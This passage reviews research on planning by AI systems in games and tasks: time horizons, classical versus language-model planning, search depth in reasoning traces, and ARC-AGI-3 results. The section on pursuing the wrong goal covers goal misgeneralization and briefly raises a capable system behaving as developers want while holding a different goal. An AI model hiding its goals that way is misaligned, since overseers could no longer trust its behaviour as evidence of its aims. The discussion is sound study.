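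Reviewing a strategy between games can also help. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had language models play the board game Settlers of Catan, where the first player to reach ten points wins, against a program that searched two moves ahead. Claude 3.7 averaged 3.7 points on its own. A second agent then studied its games and rewrote its instructions, and Claude averaged 7.2 points with the best version. The same method added only 0.1 points for Mistral Large. Each average came from just ten games.

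Outside games, the best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks is the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that evaluates them. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its growth from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

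A model with a 12-hour horizon may work reliably only for much shorter periods. If errors came at a constant rate, the formula from Sinha and colleagues would give it a horizon of just under four hours at 80% reliability and about ten minutes at 99%.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from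 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. That is a reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of any job an agent can take over, especially a job whose goal changes along the way.

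### Pursuing the wrong goal well

All these measurements assume the player is pursuing the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a very capable player can pursue a different goal.

Researchers trained a neural network on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach the coin reliably.

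The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. To check whether it was instead aiming for the wall, they made the wall passable. In all 114 runs where the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

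The reward was correct, but the training levels gave the network no reason to prefer one goal over the other. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the network became much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to handle coins placed anywhere.

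Looking further ahead would not necessarily have solved the problem. The training method produced a second network, which estimated the value of each situation and gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. A planner that used those values to judge its plans would have found a good route to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

A player's wins are therefore weak evidence of its goal if another goal would have produced the same wins. Even the changed test can mislead, because an agent may pick up the coin in passing. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent mostly did this. It didn't seek out the moved coin but collected it in 59.13% of levels, close to a baseline agent's 55.50%.

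A better test separates the intended goal from whatever usually comes with it. In chess, capturing pieces usually goes with winning, so a thousand ordinary wins may not show which of the two a player values. Plaskett's Puzzle separates them because White wins with far fewer pieces. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a more capable system with a different goal behaves as its developers want because doing so is useful to it. Even good results on varied tests may therefore not reveal its goal.

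## How far language models look ahead

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and this procedure doesn't require it to look ahead. A reasoning model, however, writes a long *reasoning trace* before it answers. When it plays a game, the trace often includes possible moves, the opponent's possible replies and revisions to the model's own choice. Researchers disagree about whether this is planning or only looks like it.

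### Recalling a plan or making one

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has long argued that language models do not plan. Kambhampati calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval", according to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*. On this view, a model recalls something similar to the answer instead of working it out, so it can write a plausible plan but cannot tell whether the plan works. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that a language model should suggest plans and other programs should check them, a design they call LLM-Modulo. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) adds that models were poor at both finding and checking solutions, for example when colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours share a colour.

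Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a test that Kambhampati's group developed in 2022. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems, in which a model must stack blocks in a given order. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that new models improved on it only slowly. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems.

Those problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 moves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Sokoban, truck deliveries and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, which are search programs that accept a formal description of any such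 problem. They also gave the models a second version of each problem in which random strings replaced all the names.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Names make no difference to a classical planner, but they should matter a lot to a model that relies on recall. GPT-4.1 fits Kambhampati's description well, since it solved nothing once random names replaced the familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. It often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, for instance identifying Sokoban from the grid and pushable objects, so it may have recalled how to solve some of them. But it never recognised the other four kinds, and it solved only seven fewer of those.

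A long, correct plan doesn't prove that a model looked far ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, a method that doesn't require comparing alternatives. Compared with the planners, the models did best on problems with repetitive actions. They did less well in Sokoban, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

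Finding the shortest plan is a harder test of foresight, because a general method usually wastes moves. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked models for the shortest complete solution to sliding-block puzzles, without tools or feedback. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle, but averaged about 8, 10 and 13 more moves than necessary, respectively.

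*SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) found that performance on simplified Sokoban puzzles fell once a solution needed more than 25 moves. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) reported that most models scored below 65% on questions about planning and could not reliably identify which actions were possible. Neither limit applies to the strongest models in general, since Corrêa and colleagues obtained several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and a plan is valid only if every action in it is possible.

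In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in each of four PlanBench categories without help, while GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49%. When GPT-5.4 translated the problems into a formal language and a classical planner found the plans, 90% to 100% were solved. Its low scores without help are odd, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same tests, so they may partly reflect how the researchers ran or graded the model.

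The claim that language models can't plan without outside help is therefore out of date for the best models. Kambhampati's advice to check their plans still holds, because language models don't guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find one if one exists. Classical planners also need far less computing power. They can solve some of these problems in seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors.

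### Search trees in written reasoning

Tests like these show whether a plan works, but not how the model found it. To study that, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning traces of models playing four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game appears online less often than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

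The researchers had 27 models play a tournament of 1,404 games. They could analyse only 14 of the models, because the companies behind the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of the models' reasoning. That left 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 turned each one into a search tree of the moves that the trace explicitly considered. If a model wrote that it could play A, that the opponent might answer in either of two places, and that it could also play B, the tree would have a breadth of two and a depth of two plies. A person also built trees by hand for 140 traces and agreed with GPT-5 about the depth in 98.6% of them.

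The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game search four to six plies deep, with better players looking further. Models with larger search trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at a higher reasoning setting. But the benefit came from breadth, since among models that considered equally many first moves, those that looked deeper did no better.

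Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper lines of play affected the choice of move. They wrote a formula that scores a position by the number of each side's unfinished lines of two, three or four pieces and by how close the pieces are to the centre. They compared four ways of using this score to predict a model's move. A small example with three legal moves shows how the four differ.

| Move | Score straight after the move | Scores after the replies in the trace |
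|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 or 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | The trace doesn't mention this move |

- **No tree.** This rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move by the position straight after it. It favours C.
- **Myopic.** This rule considers only the moves in the trace, but also scores them by the position straight after. It favours A.
- **Full tree.** This rule applies minimax to the whole tree. The opponent's best reply makes A worth −4 and B worth 0, so it favours B.
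- **Discount.** This rule mixes the last two, so that a move is worth (1 − γ) × its score straight after + γ × its minimax value. At γ = 0 it is the myopic rule and at γ = 1 the full-tree rule. In this example it favours A as long as γ is below one third.

Each rule turns its values into probabilities, with better moves more likely. The researchers fitted the weights in the scoring formula to each model's play.

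The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full tree for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. When the researchers fitted γ to the data, it was close to zero for every model. The earlier study, by contrast, found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

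A "myopic" player here is still a planner of the simplest kind, rather than a reactive player, because it looks one ply ahead. The score also counts the opponent's open lines, so it shows when a move fails to block a threat. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

The result also depends somewhat on the scoring formula. With a more general formula, γ was still zero for ten models, but it was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and both settings of GPT-OSS-120B. Those models may have made some use of the deeper lines.

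### Cutting paragraphs out of a trace

To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model choose again based on what was left. They always removed the closing paragraphs containing the decision so that the model couldn't just repeat it.

| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The announcement of the decision | 0% to 2.1% |
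| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, but restoring paragraphs that consider only the model's own first move | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, but also restoring paragraphs that consider only the opponent's reply | 2.1% to 3.7% |

Deleting the longest discussion of a move the model had rejected changed its choice at most 1.2% of the time. So the written reasoning does influence the move, but nearly all through the shallow paragraphs.

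This argument has a gap because a sentence such as "so this move wins" names only the first move. It would return with the shallow paragraphs even if the model had looked several plies ahead to reach that verdict. The experiment shows that a model can manage without the deeper lines once it has written its conclusions, but it is weaker evidence that those lines never shaped the conclusions. The comparison of the four rules doesn't have this problem, so it supports the argument better.

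Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out deep lines without using them. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree scattered across a long text. Models may also have learned to react to obvious threats instead of comparing final positions. Or the models may be right to ignore the deeper lines, if their predictions become unreliable after a ply or two.

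The figure of 1.78 plies for language models comes from counting the moves they wrote down, whereas the human figure comes from fitting a search program to people's moves. Using the fitting method for both would probably widen the gap, because the language models' moves fit a one-ply rule best. A more serious limit is that the 14 models date mostly from 2025 and played only one game. Nobody has published the same analysis for the leading models of late 2026, whose full traces are not public.

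### Look-ahead that never reaches the page

A trace may also leave out some of the planning. Chess and Sokoban networks can represent future moves without writing anything, and Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

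The researchers found that the model's internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the first word of the second line, whereas a model without foresight might look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word but no longer rhymed.

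This meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for planning, because the future word influenced both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. However, the plan covers fewer than a dozen words, and no opponent interferes with it. The experiment shows that someone who reads only the trace can underestimate how much a model plans, but it doesn't show that a model silently searches a game tree.

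### Training a language model to search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with suitable training, a system that writes from left to right can search systematically and undo its choices. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that such a system can't do either.

MAV is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on board positions written as text. It can work out the new position after a move, list the legal moves, estimate each move's chance of winning and choose the best one, so it serves as policy, world model and value estimate at once. For chess, Stockfish supplied the value estimates used in training.

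In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model for predictions. This steadily raised MAV's strength at chess.

| Search before each move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 simulations | 2988 |
| 500 simulations | 3131 |
| 2,000 simulations | 3209 |

In *internal search*, the model does the search itself, without a separate program. Schultz and colleagues trained it to produce minimax trees written out as text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how deep to search. In a single answer, the model lists its first estimates, follows the best moves to new positions, evaluates those, carries the values back to the start and chooses a move. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

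MAV played better with larger trees, so unlike the models in Chen and colleagues' study, it acted on the search it wrote out. Transformers can evidently learn to act on a written search, and the myopia of ordinary reasoning models may come from their training. That training mostly rewards correct final answers, whereas MAV had examples of every step, with evaluations from a chess engine. Few tasks outside games have such an engine, and MAV can't hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a good value estimate for general use.

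### Contests and unfamiliar card games

Contests between language models are a more direct way to compare them. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess knockout for eight general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. But results like this are weak evidence of planning. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies and did not accept strong moves alone as evidence of look-ahead. They found that few of the studies examined explicit planning. Another problem with chess is that a model will have been trained on a great deal of text about it.

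*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids familiar games by generating new ones. Its program combines deals, bets, auctions, card swaps and other steps into two-player card games, and writes a rulebook for each. In one game, the deck has eight cards and each player gets three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of losing a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three. No model can have learned the right strategy for this game from the internet, though general knowledge of poker will help.

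The researchers chose 50 varied games and measured how much each one rewards planning. They call this measure *temporal contingency* and estimated it by simulating each action with many different continuations. A game scores low if, for example, raising beats calling by two chips however the rest of the deal goes, because a player can then raise without thinking about later rounds. It scores high if raising is better when a later swap goes one way and worse when it goes the other.

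Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst models grew with temporal contingency, which is how much the best action depends on what happens later. The gap was 1.8 chips a game in the third of games with the least temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the top third. This is what one would expect if the strongest models looked ahead better.

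The reasoning traces provide similar evidence. Other language models graded 9,778 of them for planning depth. In the games with the most temporal contingency, each extra point of planning depth was associated with a gain 0.93 chips larger than in other games. This is only a correlation, and a trace can contain planning that has no effect on the move. Still, it suggests that Chen and colleagues' finding that depth didn't matter may not hold for newer models or for games that depend less on spotting threats.

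Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the equilibrium for 27 of the games. The five strongest models they tested broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra made a choice that no alternative could improve on. The hardest games were too large to solve on one machine, so nobody knows how close the models came to perfect play in those games.

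### Reasoning about an opponent

The same study tested what models do when they know the opponent's strategy. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs, and other models played against those programs. The players could read the program's strategy in the rulebook in some matches but not in others. Reading it improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips a game.

In five of the games, the researchers could also calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program. On a scale where the worst reply scores 0 and the best scores 1, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.02 when it knew the program's strategy and 0.81 when it didn't. Luck in the deals can push a score slightly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.01 with the strategy and 0.71 without it, while the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. The strong models could work out a nearly perfect reply to a strategy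 they had just read. The experiment didn't test whether they could discover a strategy by playing, because the models had no memory of earlier deals.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did include past moves. They measured how many steps of "I think that you think" a model can handle. In one of their games, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8.

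A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 70. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 68, which gives 92 with the bonus. A level-2 player expects 68 and asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Each level leads to a different number, so we can tell from the choice how many steps the player took. We can't do this in many older games, where different levels can lead to the same choice. For example, if two players divide some items and each claims whatever they expect the other to leave, a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

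Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, they described the opponent's level of reasoning in words. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out what to expect.

| Game | Correct with a description | Correct with past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49% to 91% | 81% to 91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41% to 87% | 55% to 66% |
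| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% to 93% | 10% to 18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49% to 88% | 1% to 3% |

With a description, three of the models usually gave the right answer, even at levels well beyond the four or so that people reach in experiments. Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game because it often stopped one step too early. Its individual steps were correct, and its answer was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time.

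The drop in the last two games looks like a failure to learn from the opponent's behaviour, as Zhang and Sarkar interpret it, but the way replies were marked may explain part of it. The opponent's past moves varied at random around its most likely move, and only the best reply to that one move counted as correct.

When two players divide 20 points, each receives what it claims if the claims total 20 or less. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets 80% of its claim and the other gets nothing. Suppose the opponent's most likely claim is 18. According to the formula that generated the past moves, the opponent claims 18 less than half the time and otherwise almost always claims less. The study counts 17 as correct, but 17 undercuts only a claim of 18 or more, and claiming 14 would earn over 50% more on average than claiming 17. In the game where players ask for 50 to 70, the past moves usually vary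 much less, and the models did well.

The same problem affects the highest level of that game. The correct answer is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The opponent asked for 52 only about three-quarters of the time, so asking for 50 would earn about 68 on average, less than the 70 that asking for 70 always earns.

Models have shown clearer weaknesses in repeated play. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model playing Leduc hold'em, a simple form of poker with a six-card deck. More than 47% of the model's planning steps relied on unsupported assumptions. In some cases, it assumed one thing about the opponent's hand and reversed it a step later. When asked several times about the same situation, it put the chance of a particular move by the opponent anywhere from 10% to 90%. It would be sensible to ignore the deeper lines of a search when predictions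 are this unstable.

The researchers then gave the model an equilibrium strategy as a starting point, a running estimate of the opponent's style, and notes on what it might have overlooked in similar situations. With all three, its average winnings against six types of opponent rose from 0.78 to 1.14 a game. Adding only the equilibrium strategy raised them to 0.95, and adding only the estimate of the opponent's style raised them to 0.93.

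Another approach is to train the model to look ahead. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with an added term that, like LOLA's, accounts for how the other player will learn. The models were trained on a cooperative guessing game and a competitive game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word. They also improved at strategic games they had not been trained on.

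## Games whose rules and goals are not given

GENSTRAT's card games were new to the models that played them, but each one came with a rulebook. MuZero can learn a game without a rulebook, but it needs a reward and a lot of practice. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player starts with no instructions and no practice. The player has a few controls and must find out what they do, what counts as winning, and how to win in as few moves as possible.

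### Inside a game

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and selecting a cell. After each action, the player gets a new picture, or a short series of pictures if something has moved. Nothing changes while the player thinks. At launch, the foundation told language models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to give their answers.

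Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player learn the controls, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. A public game with the code name cd82, which involves a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner, shows the four abilities that the foundation wants to test:

- **Exploration.** The player tries the controls and sees that one rotates the container and another pours paint.
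- **Modelling.** It works out how these effects fit together. The container has to face the right way before the paint comes out.
- **Goal-setting.** It decides what to aim for, which here is to reproduce the picture in the corner.
- **Planning.** It finds a series of actions that will do this, and changes course if something unexpected happens.

Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 completed it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

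The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters or numbers, and green never means "go". To keep the games different, the foundation checks whether any two could be solved by one program less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too similar. The foundation also wants random key presses to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it accepts some lucky wins on first levels.

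The 135 games are divided into three sets. The 25 public games are the easiest, and anyone can practise on them, so a high score there means little. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 *semi-private* games. The models' developers are not given these games, but the games pass through their servers during a test. The foundation uses the other 55 games, which are *fully private*, for its annual competition.

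### Working out a score

If h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took, the score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In April 2026, the foundation said that it stopped models in the official tests after five times the human number of actions to save money, so the lowest possible score for a completed level was 4%.

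Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an agent completes four of a game's five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

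The agent scores 4.75/15, or 32%. Because it did not complete the fifth level, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, no matter how quickly it played the first four. The total score is the average over all games.

Accounts of the baseline differ because the rules changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and the maximum score for a level was 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the change to the median player and a maximum of 1.15 on 14 April. The median player here is the third-best of four or five people who completed the level. The old baseline depended too much on luck, since in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The foundation's April paper applies the maximum before squaring, which would allow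 a level score of 1.32, but ARC Prize's current rules set the maximum at 1.15.

The extra 15% lets an agent score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as matching it on all of them. If an agent needs twice the baseline on level 1 of the game above but earns 1.15 on each of the other levels, its average is 1.09, which counts as 100%.

### What people can do

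ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. By this it means that at least two people completed each game, out of a panel of usually about ten, not that a typical person can complete them all. On the public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players completed r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Missing only the last level lowers the score by between 18% and 29%, depending on the number of levels. Since 58% of attempts were unfinished, the average over all attempts must be below 90%, even on these easier games.

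*momom2's shortform* also argues that the foundation's scoring exaggerates the gap between people and machines, because the foundation chose a metric that guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below human level and can't measure anything above it. The human baseline does leave out everyone who failed a level, but squaring explains only part of the gap. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. With h/a in place of (h/a)², it would have scored at most about 7%, because an average can't exceed the square root of the average of the squares. The criticism about performance above human level is stronger, because a model that reaches 100% can't raise its score further, however few moves it needs.

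### How early models failed

The first programs to do well relied very little on understanding the games. In a preview competition in summer 2025, the winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the pictures it had seen and the actions that led between them. This map is a limited world model, because it covers only situations the player has already visited. Both programs relied on trying a great many actions. StochasticGoose's approach collapsed once the organisers started scoring action efficiency, and its developer, Dries Smit, explained why in an interview with Tim Scarfe.

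Language models did worse. In the foundation's April figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the reasoning they wrote during those runs. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings.

The models' most common problem was noticing individual effects without combining them into an understanding of the whole game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container and then use the paint to copy the picture in the corner. In another game, cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place objects at step 23, but then pursued the wrong target and began to follow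 a progress bar that did not exist.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, a game that involves combinations of keys, might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The model built a complete theory of how to play from a vague resemblance and used its actions on the wrong thing.

In both cases, the models had the wrong rules or the wrong goal, so better search would not have helped much. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed the best classical planner when Corrêa and colleagues described each problem to it in full, but it scored only 0.40% in ARC-AGI-3, where it had to find the rules and the goal itself.

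### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose to 100% in about eight months, but many models have two very different scores, depending on how much of their earlier reasoning they can use. With the *standard harness*, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a *provider adapter*, the software keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains.

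| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The April figure comes from the launch set-up, in which a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, while the other figures come from ARC Prize.

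GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a large step up from the previous record of 1.5% and from the 0.43% GPT-5.5 had scored three months earlier. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. The next big jump came on 3 September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The set-up can change which model leads. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a provider adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi) gives Fable's score with the standard harness as 79%, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%.

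Smaller models still score close to what the leading models scored on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small and 5.81% for a fast version of DeepSeek V4.1, all from October or November. Inkling 2 Small also scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, where a model sees a few examples of a pattern and must apply it to a new picture, so it can evidently infer a rule from examples chosen for it. ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to produce its own examples by acting, and then use what it has learned.

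### Thinking time and memory

Astra's results clearly improved with extra thinking, but only with the standard harness. Guez and colleagues proposed this kind of improvement as one of the signs of planning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
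| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Thinking more before each move made the whole test cheaper, because Astra solved the games in fewer moves and so produced fewer answers. The adapter scores are already so close to 100% that extra thinking can barely raise them.

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This is 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. In the 167 cases where Astra solved a game at the same reasoning setting with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times as fast, so the higher score did not come from more computation.

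A player that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again from its notes at every move, and it can easily lose track of what it was trying to do. This would matter less in a game like chess, where the board position and the known rules contain nearly everything the player needs. In an unfamiliar game, the most valuable information is what the player has found out so far. The difference between the harnesses is therefore better evidence about keeping a world model than about looking ahead with one.

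### Writing the rules as a program

A world model can be a computer program. A harness called Schema has a language model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against past moves, and use it to plan.

Suppose a container is at the top of the screen, and pressing a key moves it to the right. The model might write a rule that the key moves the container a quarter turn clockwise around the screen. This rule gives the right result on the recorded picture, but so would a rule that the key switches the container between the top and the right. The two rules predict different results for a second press, so the player should press the key again. If the container moves to the bottom, the model keeps the first rule and discards the second.

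Keeping several possible explanations of a game's rules makes exploration more purposeful than trying keys at random, because the best experiment is an action for which the remaining explanations predict different results. This method resembles AIXI, which considers all possible programs and drops any that make a wrong prediction, except that a language model proposes only a few plausible programs.

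Once the program correctly predicts the result of every past move, the model can plan inside it without using up any moves. With five keys, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 ways to make eight moves. A computer can try them all in the program and then play only the best sequence in the real game. The plan can still fail if a later level introduces something new, but the failed prediction shows the model which rule to revise.

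Google DeepMind used a similar method for games with opponents. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues gave a language model a description of a game's rules and records of play. The model wrote Python code that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one and detects when the game has ended. The researchers checked the code against the records, and the model corrected any errors in it. Monte Carlo tree search then used the code to choose moves. For games with hidden cards, the language model also wrote code to guess what a player could not see.

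The researchers tested the system on ten games, four of which they had invented. In nine of them, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The language model only has to describe the game correctly, and a conventional search looks ahead, which avoids the shallow search that Chen and colleagues found in written reasoning. The problem is easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the system starts with the rules in words and a definition of winning.

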